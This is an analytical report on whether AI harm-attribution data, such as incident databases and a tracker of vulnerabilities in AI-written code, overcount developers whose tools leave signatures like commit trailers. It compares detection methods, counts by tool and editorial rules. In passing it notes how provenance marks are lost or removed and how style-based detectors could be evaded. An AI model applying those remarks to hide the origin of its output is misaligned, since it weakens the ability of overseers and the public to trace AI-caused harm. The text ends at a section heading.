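# Whether harm attribution data penalize AI developers whose systems are traceable

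## How a harm becomes a count against a named developer

Georgia Tech researchers keep a tracker of security flaws in AI-written code. By March 2026, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had appeared in it more often than any other tool. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, said this was mostly because Claude Code "always leaves a signature", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

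Some AI systems leave marks that identify their developer, and others leave few or none. Any count of AI harms by developer therefore depends partly on how often people can tell who made the system. A company whose systems are easy to recognise may be blamed for more recorded harms than a rival whose systems do just as much damage. That extra blame, at equal harm, is the traceability penalty. Whether it exists in practice has to be tested with data, since heavy use or a worse product would also raise a company's count.

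Traceability is how easily someone can link an AI system's output or action to the system and its developer. A coding agent that saves its changes to a project from an account in its own name is highly traceable, while an autocomplete suggestion that a programmer accepts and saves as their own work is hardly traceable. A provenance signal is the mark or record that lets someone make this link. The signature Zhao had in mind is usually a commit trailer, a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" at the end of the message that accompanies a code change (a commit).

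The developer builds or supplies the system, and the deployer operates or uses it where the harm occurs. When a law firm files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, the firm is the deployer and the company that built the chatbot is the developer. A harm attribution dataset records harmful events and whose system was involved in each. One example is the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mostly from news reports, whose editors record the alleged developer and the alleged deployer in separate fields. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that an "implicated" system need not be the sole cause of the harm and that the database does not adjudicate every claim, so a developer's count in it is a count of public allegations that name the developer.

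Definitions of "deployer" differ in borderline cases. The database lists as deployers a group of hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the EU AI Act, under which a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer, and reassigns the roles from the incident records. Two tallies of the same events can therefore differ on who was responsible, even if traceability plays no part.

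### The filters between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm occurs and someone could notice it.
- Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: a record of the harm comes into being and survives.
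- Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

A harm that fails at any filter never appears in the database. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively", so modest differences grow quickly. If one sort of harm has a 50% chance of passing each filter, about 1.6% of cases reach the database. With a 70% chance at each filter, about 12% do, more than seven times the share.

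Epidemiologists do the same calculation for infections. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, an Australian study, multiplies four probabilities: that a sick person sees a doctor, that the doctor takes a stool sample, that the laboratory finds the pathogen, and that the result reaches the health authorities. The product is the share of infections that appear in official figures. Dividing the official figure by this share gives an estimate of the true number, so if one infection in ten is reported, each reported case represents ten infections.

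At the detection filter, the number of harms found depends heavily on how hard people look. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (2026), a medical review, compares how often hospitals found blood clots in the veins of patients with head injuries. Where doctors investigated only when a patient's condition called for it, they found clots in 5.5% of patients. One hospital group that scanned patients on the seventh day found them in 15.1%, and another that scanned twice a week in intensive care found them in 20.7%. The patients differed, so some of the gap may be real, but the review considers screening intensity a major cause. Something similar is probably true of AI companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents, warns that the abuse reports and account bans that OpenAI and Anthropic publish reflect their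 investment in tools for finding abuse.

Other harms go unreported whoever made the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, points out that growing dependency on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event to report. People also hide some uses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of unsanctioned use at work or in study, which may be very common yet seldom reach a database.

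Mengesha and colleagues call their second filter "attribution", by which they mean recognizing that AI was involved at all. Identifying the developer is a further step, and their funnel has no separate filter for it. The victim of a telephone scam may learn that the voice was synthetic without anyone learning whose software produced it. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer that the developer is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from the style of an output or a company's market share. If no source establishes the developer, the entry lists a general class such as "generative AI developers", or no developer at all.

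Many recorded harms are never linked to a named developer. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and used a language model to work out, from each record and the articles it cites, which organisations had provided or deployed the system. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, 1,706 (45%) name neither a provider nor a deployer. The share that name a developer is below 55%, because some of the remaining incidents will name only a deployer. These figures cover only harms that reached a database, and they don't show whose systems were involved in the unattributed incidents. Those incidents might have come from every developer in proportion to its share of misuse, in which case no developer is treated unfairly, or mostly from a few developers whose products are hard to recognise.

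The remaining filters depend on a small number of people and on editorial rules. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors sent in articles they had come across. Datasets also differ in scope, so one may include an event that another excludes. A security flaw that an AI tool wrote into a program qualifies for the Georgia Tech tracker as soon as it has a public advisory. Atherton and McGregor generally class the same flaw as an "issue" and count it as an incident only when someone exploits it, or nearly does.

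### The arithmetic

For comparing developers, the funnel reduces to five quantities:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × detection rate × identification rate × recording rate

Exposure is the amount of use that could lead to harm, such as the number of conversations held or commits written. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use. The detection rate is the share of those harms that someone notices and attributes to an AI system. The identification rate is the share of a developer's detected harms for which that developer is correctly named. The recording rate is the share of those correctly identified harms that someone reports and a database accepts.

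Suppose two developers, A and B, each have 1,000,000 uses and cause one harm per 10,000 uses. People detect half of the harms. The only difference is that people can name A in 90% of its detected cases and B in 10%. 80% of these identified cases end up in the database.

| | A | B | B, if twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Detected | 50 | 50 | 100 |
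| Developer correctly named | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Recorded against the developer | 36 | 4 | 8 |

When A and B cause equal harm, A has 36 entries and B has 4. The penalty is 32 entries, or nine to one. If B's system became twice as harmful, B would still have only 8 entries, and a reader of the database would think the more dangerous product was much safer. B would have to be nine times as harmful as A for their counts to be equal.

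B's other harms may still be in the data. If editors accept cases without a named developer at the same 80% rate, the database also holds 40 unidentified cases in the equal-harm example, and 36 of them are B's. The rate may well be lower, because journalists may be less interested in a story with no company in it. The database would then hold fewer than 40 unidentified cases, but the named counts would still be 36 and 4.

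The 90% and 10% are invented, but real tools also differ greatly in the traces they leave. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for signs of AI tools. In the December 2024 snapshot, 385,668 commits made by the coding platform Replit carried the message "Generated by Replit". The coding tool Cursor had left configuration files in 28,909 projects, but the search found no commits that bore its mark. Someone tracing flaws back through commits at that time could have attributed many to Replit but none to Cursor.

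A product's identification rate also depends on which marks the counter searches for. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in a snapshot from October 2025 by combining a search for its account with one for its trailers and other messages. Searching for the account alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of them. Claude Code ranked second among coding agents by the combined method and would have ranked fifth by account alone. These figures are not identification rates, because nobody knows how many commits the tools actually wrote.

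The formula also treats all harms alike, though severe ones probably pass every filter more easily (the Australian researchers expected this of severe stomach illness and adjusted for it). It assumes one entry per harm, but databases can contain several entries for one harm or one entry for many. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the press weeks later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms. The formula also leaves out mistaken attribution, which could add harms caused by another company's system to a well-known developer's count.

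A provenance signal can also affect more than one term. Retained logs help an investigator name the developer, and they may be the reason anyone noticed the harm. If logs raised A's detection rate from 50% to 75%, A's count would rise from 36 to 54 even though it did the same amount of harm.

### Rival explanations of a high count

A developer's count is one number and the formula has five unknowns, so a ninefold lead has many possible causes. The developer's systems may be used nine times as much, be nine times as harmful, or be nine times as easy to identify. The developer may be famous, so that journalists report its failures and ignore those of others. Causes may also combine, such as three times the use with three times the traceability.

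In the Georgia Tech case, traceability is only part of the explanation. Infosecurity Magazine suggested that Claude Code's wide use might also account for its place on the list. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an announcement from April 2026, quotes Zhao as saying that Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot together made up most of the detected flaws, but only "partly because they leave the clearest signatures". Neither source quotes Zhao on how much of the result the signatures explain.

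More use is the easiest explanation to test, since in principle dividing the count by exposure is enough. In the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful chatbot responses in the United States rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025 while the relevant conversations tripled, so the rate per conversation fell. Comparing developers by rate removes differences in use but does not rule out the other explanations. A and B in the table have equal exposure, so the ratio between them remains nine to one.

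Dividing marked harms by marked uses does remove the effect of traceability if the same mark identifies both, because the identification rate cancels. Suppose 90% of A's uses carry its mark and 10% of B's do. A then has 36 recorded harms in 900,000 marked uses and B has 4 in 100,000, which is one in 25,000 for both. If B is twice as harmful, its rate correctly doubles to one in 12,500. This works only if marked and unmarked uses are equally harmful and the detection and recording rates are also equal. The first condition is doubtful for code. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatures are optional and that studies relying on them measure only the use that programmers choose to disclose. People who leave the signature on may review their code more or less carefully than people who remove it.

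Measuring real differences in safety requires evidence in which the developer is known from the start. Researchers could give every tool the same tasks and count the flaws in each tool's output. If Claude Code produced more flaws per task, part of its lead in the attribution data would reflect a real difference in safety. Laboratory tasks may differ from real work, though, and such a test covers only the harms someone thought to test for.

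Fame is harder to isolate, because it can affect whether anyone notices a harm, reports it or names the company. Allmendinger and colleagues accept that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The number of news reports attached to each incident is an unreliable measure of fame, because *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that it often reflects a single prolific submitter. One such submitter described stopping when new articles had nothing to add or when time ran out. A better measure would come from outside the database, such as how often newspapers mention the company in stories unrelated to harm.

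Comparing different kinds of dataset would also help. Journalists largely decide what enters the AI Incident Database. Georgia Tech's tracker, Vibe Security Radar, starts from public security advisories, where press interest should matter less, but it depends entirely on signatures, and its stated limitations include being unable to detect tools that leave none. A famous developer with unmarked products should therefore rank high in the database and low in the tracker, while an obscure developer with signed products should rank low in the database and high in the tracker. Comparing products from the same company would help for a similar reason. GitHub's Copilot has a coding agent that commits under its own account, and it also offers inline suggestions that, in Zhao's words, "leave no trace at all". The company's reputation is the same for both, although the amount of use and the type of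 work differ.

The most direct evidence for a penalty would come from a case where the marks changed and nothing else did. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, may provide one. Horikawa and colleagues report that it changed its default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. If flaws attributed to Copilot rose and fell with the default, while Copilot's use and underlying models hardly changed, traceability would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to date each flaw by when the code was written, because discovery can come much later. Each release has few known flaws, so the test might also be inconclusive.

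Another approach is to identify the unmarked cases by some other means and see whether the ranking changes. The classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) used 33,580 pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) to tell five coding agents apart by their habits, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.2%. But all of those pull requests came from agents, so it only had to say which one. Horikawa and colleagues tried the harder task of finding agents' commits among those of humans, with the signatures masked. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits, and when the best detector on the full test set flagged a commit, it was right about a third of the time. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct, since "human" in their data means only that no recognised signature was present. Even so, one of their detectors did barely better than chance on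 Claude Code's commits when it was trained without any of them. That performance is too weak to reassign individual flaws from one company to another.

The penalty arises only when identification rates differ between developers, so a mark that every system carried would not create it. If people could identify A and B in 90% of their cases, each would have 36 entries; at 10%, each would have 4. Universal marking would raise every developer's count but keep the comparison fair, provided the marks survived equally well. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Two tools that sign their work by default can therefore have very different identification rates if users of one remove the signature more often.

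## Vulnerability counts for AI coding tools

Version-control systems record who changed each line of a program and when, so someone who finds a flaw can often look up the change that introduced it, even years later. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar uses these records to trace flaws in public advisories back to AI tools. Many of these flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, the standard identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability.

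### From an advisory to a tool's name

The method that the Vibe Security Radar team describes comes down to five steps:

1. Collect security advisories from public databases, including the GitHub Advisory Database and the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. Find the commit that fixed each flaw, through links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
3. Trace the repaired code back to the commit that introduced the flaw, using "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line.
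4. Check that commit for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author trailers, bot email addresses and standard phrases in the commit message.
5. Have a language model check causation. The model first studies the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether each signed commit introduced the problem. If it rules them all out, the flaw leaves the count.

Suppose two programmers publish the same login function with the same missing check. One had Claude Code write it, and the commit ends with "Co-authored-by: Claude". The other accepted an inline suggestion from Copilot and committed it under their own name. Security researchers later report both flaws, and the maintainers fix them. Both flaws pass the first three steps. At the fourth, Claude Code's flaw goes on to the language model and Copilot's is excluded. Copilot's flaw isn't even counted as an unidentified case, because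 nothing in the record distinguishes it from a human's mistake.

A tool on the list of 40 can still have an identification rate near zero. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether a programmer used an assistant inside a code editor (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*). Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks, leave far more traces.

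Most advisories drop out before the signature check. On 24 March 2026, the dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 46,831 scanned advisories, and about 11,200 of them (24%) had a fix. Losing the rest lowers every tool's count but should have little effect on the ranking, unless programmers use some tools mainly for closed-source software, which the tracker does not cover.

### The March 2026 count

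The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports 74 confirmed CVEs among 43,849 advisories as of 20 March 2026. Fourteen were critical and 25 were high-risk. About 18 dated from 2025, followed by 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. By 24 March the total was 78.

Part of the rise may come from a surge in advisories of every kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,492 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database for 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years.

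Of the 35 cases in March, The Register attributed 27 to Claude Code, 4 to GitHub Copilot, 2 to Devin, and one each to Aether and Cursor. The split of all 74 cases is less certain. *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes*, on the website Intelligibberish, attributes 49 to Claude Code and 15 to Copilot, which fits Zhao's statement that the two tools make up most of the detected cases. If these counts are right, Claude Code's share rose from 56% of the cases before March to 77% in March. The Register attributed Claude Code's lead to a surge in popularity.

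Zhao thinks the true total is five to ten times the confirmed one, and gave Infosecurity Magazine an estimate of roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. Zhao's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on users' own computers. It had more than 300 security advisories, and its programmers relied heavily on AI tools. But they had removed most traces of those tools, so the Georgia Tech team could confirm only about 20 cases.

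Zhao's range of 400 to 700 is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw. The example shows that the tracker misses a lot, but the range doesn't follow from it. If AI tools had written all 300 flaws, OpenClaw's true number would be 15 times the confirmed one, and if they had written half, it would be seven or eight times. Nobody knows which is closer, or whether other projects strip their traces as thoroughly.

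OpenClaw also accounts for about 20 of the 74 confirmed cases, more than a quarter. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Georgia Tech SSLab dashboard of 24 March concern OpenClaw, and all five name Claude Code. A change in how this one project handles trailers could therefore shift the ranking. The project's advisories have kept increasing, and Segal and colleagues counted 629 by September.

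Zhao also argues that many vulnerabilities caused by AI tools go uncounted because of how much code the tools write. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. Zhao told The Register that if AI tools had caused only 74 of roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities, AI-generated code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code. Zhao doesn't believe it is, and says the low count "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality".

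This argument is weaker than the one from OpenClaw. The team could trace only about a quarter of the advisories to a fix, so the fairer comparison is 74 out of some 10,500, or 0.7%. The 4% figure is also for commits from February 2026, while many of the advisories concern code that people wrote long before Claude Code existed. The remaining gap may still reflect missed cases, but its size is little help in estimating how many.

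### Which tools leave marks in commits

Khosravani and Mockus conducted a census of more than 180 million repositories and found that searching for Claude Code's account alone caught only 3.3% of its detected commits. The Radar team avoids that error by also searching for trailers, but trailers are incomplete too. In its April 2026 snapshot, the census found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects but signed Claude commits in only 63.6% of them. Developers of the other projects may have set up the tool without using it, or used it without leaving a signature. Zhao's remark that Claude Code "always" signs its work is probably too strong.

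Copilot's visibility has changed much more. In the December 2024 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found its configuration files in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any trace of it. By October 2025, Copilot's autonomous coding agent had signed 1,127,201 commits, more than any other agent in the census. Since inline suggestions leave no trace, a Copilot entry in the Radar almost certainly comes from the agent, and the total is almost useless for judging the inline suggestions that made Copilot popular.

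Some agents are easy to find in pull requests and nearly absent from commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

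The columns cover different periods because AIDev's pull requests end in July 2025, while the commits run into the autumn. Even when Khosravani and Mockus restricted the Claude Code comparison to the same months, a search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects where they had found its commits. The commit search, in turn, found Codex in 37 of the 84,704 AIDev projects with Codex pull requests.

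The difference comes from how the tools deliver their work. Codex works in the cloud and submits its changes as a pull request. When maintainers accept a pull request, they often "squash" its commits into a single new one, which can remove the agent's signature. Claude Code usually commits directly from the programmer's computer, with its trailer attached.

The Radar may therefore trace a flaw from Codex back to a squashed commit with no mark on it. Codex was the largest agent in AIDev, but in March it was not among the seven tools on the Georgia Tech SSLab chart of vulnerabilities by month. The team may recover some of these cases, since one recent entry has a "PR" label beside the tool's name, which suggests that someone also checked the pull request.

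Khosravani and Mockus probably found no commits by Cursor because they searched for a "[cursor]" suffix on authors' names, which nobody seems to use. On 20 October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 40,700 commits on GitHub that carried the email address of Cursor's agent. Khosravani and Mockus had set out to combine every kind of trace and still missed a major tool's commits. A security tracker can easily do the same, and a pattern missing from its list would make that tool look harmless.

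### Whether style can replace signatures

Zhao told Georgia Tech that the team was building models to close these gaps by recognising AI code "from the code itself", without any metadata. Two studies from later in 2026 suggest that this will be difficult.

Horikawa and colleagues used 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories to search for commits by five agents with the signatures masked. They tested their detectors only on repositories not used in training.

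They report two measures that give very different impressions. The first is AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector reached 0.859, so it ranked such a pair correctly about six times in seven.

The second is precision, the share of flagged commits that came from an agent. It depends on how common agent commits are. In the test data, agents made 5.9% of commits, or 590 in every 10,000. The best detector caught about 290 of those but also flagged about 590 of the 9,410 human commits, for a precision of 0.332. When humans write most of the code, even a small error rate on human commits can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

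A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues also flagged only the 1% of commits that another detector scored highest, and precision was still only 0.316.

The detectors also relied mainly on the length of the commit message, so they learned less about code than the AUC suggests. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, against 10 for humans. A detector given only the code change had an AUC of 0.716. This fell to 0.533, close to guessing, when Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same repository and month. Telling the agent to write short messages would remove most of what the detectors use to identify it.

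Detection performance also changed with how the tools wrote commit messages. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip came when fewer of Copilot's commits followed its usual message template. If the Radar team used a detector like this, the number of flaws recorded for a tool could fall by half because its maker had changed a template.

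Ghaleb (2026) reports much better results with AgenTag, a system that identifies agents from pull requests after removing signatures, links, templates and the tools' own names. It separated AI pull requests from human ones with a balanced F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 0.89. A version that used only the title and description scored 0.81 on repositories outside its training data.

Some of AgenTag's advantage is real, because a pull request has a title, a description and often several commits, so it contains more writing to examine than a single commit. But much of the advantage comes from Ghaleb's "balanced" test, which used equal numbers of AI and human pull requests. If AgenTag was right about 89% of the time for both groups, and only 5.9% of pull requests came from AI, its precision would fall to about 34%, nearly the same as Horikawa's figure. It would still catch far more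 of the agents' work.

When Horikawa and colleagues ran their detectors on a balanced sample, the best F1 score was 0.780. AgenTag scored 0.769 using only commit messages. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about how much a commit message reveals, but they differ in how much other text the system can read and how rare the AI cases are.

Some of AgenTag's apparent false alarms were correct, and the same may be true of some in the commit study. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 5.0% of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests. The share was 39.1% among those that AgenTag rated more than 90% likely to be AI work, even though its input did not include those signs.

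Detecting that an agent wrote something is only half of the task, since a count by developer also needs the agent's name. AgenTag does this well for some tools and badly for others. These are its F1 scores for each agent, from pull-request text and commit messages, before and after removal of the identifying marks:

| Agent | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
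| GitHub Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Claude Code has the highest count in the Radar, but it is the hardest of the five tools to recognise without its marks. Ghaleb had only 458 pull requests from Claude Code, against 21,793 from Codex, so a larger sample might narrow the difference. On these results, using style to assign unsigned flaws would identify more of Codex's and Copilot's than of Claude Code's. Identification rates would still be unequal, but now in Claude Code's favour.

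Identifying a tool by its style also works worst in the cases where it would help the Radar most. AgenTag relies on pull requests, but Claude Code's work rarely arrives in one. If a programmer deleted the trailer and committed a flaw directly, there may be only a short commit message and the code to analyze.

### Claude Code's lead and the safety of its code

The Radar shows that identification rates for coding tools differ enormously, for reasons unrelated to how much harm the tools do. This meets one condition for a traceability penalty. In OpenClaw, only about 20 of more than 300 advisories were confirmed as cases because the traces had been deleted. Deleting them did not make the software safer.

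It is harder to say how much of Claude Code's lead comes from this, because the missing flaws could also be Claude Code's. All five recent OpenClaw entries list it, so many of the deleted trailers may have listed it too. In that case, the tracker understates Claude Code's count, perhaps by more than any other tool's. But if the missing flaws came mostly from tools that never sign, the tracker overstates Claude Code's share. The confirmed cases fit both possibilities.

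For comparison, Segal and colleagues searched the commits that security advisories cite, which are usually the repairs, for signs of AI tools. They found 448 advisories with a direct credit to an AI tool. Claude appeared in 306 of them (68%), Copilot in 57, Cursor in 42 and Codex in 12. Claude's share of the signed repairs is close to its reported 66% share of the signed flaws.

If Claude Code were unusually careless, its share of the flaws would probably be larger than its share of the repairs. The two shares are similar, which suggests that heavy use and reliable signatures account for much of its lead in both, but the data don't show how much each contributes. Segal and colleagues warn against reading their figures as market shares, because tools differ in how consistently they add trailers. The comparison is also rough because the repair data run to September 2026 and the flaw data only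 to March, and programmers may prefer one tool for repairs and another for new features.

The same study shows that relying on a signature can lead to blaming the wrong party. The search first returned 498 advisories, 29 of them only because a human co-author was named Devin, like the coding agent. One such person accounted for nearly all of these errors. After manual checks, the agent had three advisories. Without the checks, its total would have been more than ten times too high. A tool with a more distinctive name would avoid this problem.

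Even a complete count of vulnerabilities would not show which tools are safer, because the tools do different work. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's classifiable pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Devin is a single tool, so the difference comes from how people use it. New features probably create more openings for attack than small repairs do. A tool used mainly to build new features could therefore have more vulnerabilities per commit than an equally safe tool used mainly for maintenance.

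Khosravani and Mockus also offer some evidence in Claude Code's favour. For each bug fix by a human, they checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. The ratio was 0.38 for the agent OpenHands and 0.56 for the agent Aider. This is weak evidence about security because it covers bugs of every kind, and the true previous change is often missing because the data lack many recent commits. The "human" commits also include unsigned AI work. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that Claude Code tops the Radar because its code is unusually bad.

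Laboratory tests avoid the identification problem. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI-generated code, cites a test by Pearce and colleagues in which Copilot produced vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. The Register reported that Georgetown University researchers found bugs in about 48% of the code snippets from five models, including GPT-4. These results show that a tool can write a lot of insecure code and hardly appear in a tracker. Neither test included Claude Code, so the results don't show whether it is more or less safe than its rivals. The tests also used different tasks and different definitions of a flaw, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the tools tested.

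## How general AI incident databases name developers

Most AI harms leave no record of the tool involved, unlike code commits, which can carry a tool's signature for years. General incident databases cover car crashes, cloned voices, wrongful arrests and court filings with invented citations. When they name a developer, the name usually comes from a journalist, a court document or the person who used the system.

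In the AI Incident Database (AIID), anyone can submit a published report through a web form. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, and they enter the developer's name. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) also combines public submissions with editorial review. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AIAAIC cases, describes the repository as the largest crowdsourced collection. AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents, so a company can be listed because people criticised its product, even if no harm was confirmed.

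The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's system then picks out the AI incidents and sorts them by categories that include sector, country, people affected, severity and type of harm, but not developer. Anyone who wants to compare companies has to extract their names from the articles, so the comparison depends on which companies journalists name.

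*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A developer's count could therefore fall because journalists had lost interest in the kind of harm linked to its systems.

The fourth collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the first, the AIID, by risk, cause and severity. The tracker ranks "alleged developers", the name of an AIID field, so it appears to inherit the AIID editors' decisions about whom to name. Agreement between the tracker and the AIID about a company is therefore not independent evidence.

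### The AIID's rules for naming a developer

Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 rules require the AIID's editors to have evidence before they name a developer, such as a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a credible attribution. Editors may not infer the developer from a corporate relationship alone.

One example is a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. Editors list the firm as the deployer, along with the general class "law firms". When no source identifies the tool used in such a case, editors are not allowed to infer it from the firm's list of clients. They can enter "AI-assisted legal drafting systems" as the system, but no company as its developer. If a lawyer in another case tells the judge that the citations came from ChatGPT, editors record OpenAI as the developer. Both filings may have come from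 the same product, but only the second is attributed to a developer because the lawyer named the tool. Traceability in these databases often depends on such admissions rather than on watermarks or logs.

Many older AIID records have "Unknown" in place of a missing name. Atherton and McGregor make these tags a high priority for cleanup because they convey nothing useful and distort totals. Editors replace them with a general class, such as "chatbot developers", or remove them. If a later report identifies the developer, they revise the entry.

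The ban on guessing protects companies from blame for harms they may not have caused. Suppose chatbot X causes 60 harms and chatbot Y causes 40. Sources name X in 40 of its cases but Y in only 10, because Y mostly runs inside other companies' products without its own brand. The table compares the AIID's rule with one that assigns every unclear case to the more popular chatbot, which is X:

| | X | Y | No company named |
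|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harms | 60 | 40 | – |
| Editors name only what sources establish | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Editors assign unclear cases to X | 90 | 10 | 0 |

X caused one and a half times as much harm as Y, but it has four times as many entries under the AIID's rule and nine times as many under the guessing rule. The AIID's rule is fair to X in each case because it attributes harm to X only when there is evidence. But it attributes the 50 unclear cases to neither developer, and Y caused 30 of them, so the totals still make X look much worse compared with Y than it is.

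Those 50 cases are still useful if they carry a class tag. Including them puts the harms caused by X between 40 and 90 and those caused by Y between 10 and 60, so the named counts alone do not prove that X did more harm.

Editors often tag an incident with both a company and its class. A Waymo crash, for example, gets both "Waymo LLC" and "automated driving system developers". The total for a class therefore includes incidents whose developer is named. To get such a range from the real database, a researcher would have to download it, select the incidents with the class tag and drop those that also name a developer.

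Some cases with unidentified developers would still be missing. The label "generative AI developers" can be used when the company is unknown, but Atherton and McGregor reserve "deepfake technology developers" for cases in which a source identifies the developer. An anonymous deepfake may therefore have an empty developer field. The researcher could find it through the field for the implicated system, which might contain "deepfake technology".

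The cleanup will also make old and new figures hard to compare, because the number of "Unknown" tags will fall even if editors have not identified any more developers.

### What the MIT percentages measure

The developers of almost half of the reported incidents are unknown, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*. Among incidents since 2015 whose developer is one of the ten most frequently reported, OpenAI ranks first with 14% and Meta second with 10%.

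If almost half of all incidents have no known developer, the ten most reported developers can account for only a little over half. OpenAI's 14% share of those developers' incidents is then about 7% of all incidents.

The definition also implies that the other eight developers average at least 9.5% of the set each, almost level with Meta, because OpenAI and Meta together have 24%. A near tie among nine companies is possible but would be surprising. Perhaps "unknown" is counted as one of the ten developers. If it made up half of the set, the other seven would average about 4% each, and OpenAI would have 28% of the incidents in the set with a named developer. This is a conjecture, and it fits the published wording less well, but it shows how much the meaning of "14%" depends on the denominator.

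The figure of almost half is uncertain. *From Incidents to Insights* analysed the 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025. The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of them and both unknown in 9.4%. Only one was known in the remaining 19.1%, so the developer was unknown in at most 28.5%.

Newer cases may explain some of the difference. If the MIT figure covers all 1,600 incidents in the tracker, roughly three-quarters of those added since March 2025 would have to lack a named developer. Definitions probably matter too, since one analyst may count a tag such as "chatbot developers" as a known developer and another may not.

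*From Incidents to Insights* found that 80% of the incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. The same data include 41 Tesla crashes. A crashed car is easy to trace to its manufacturer, but a deepfake seldom shows which program made it. A company that runs its own system under its own name is also easy to identify. Large technology companies were the developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents, but in 68% of those where one organisation was both.

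### Company counts in the pooled data

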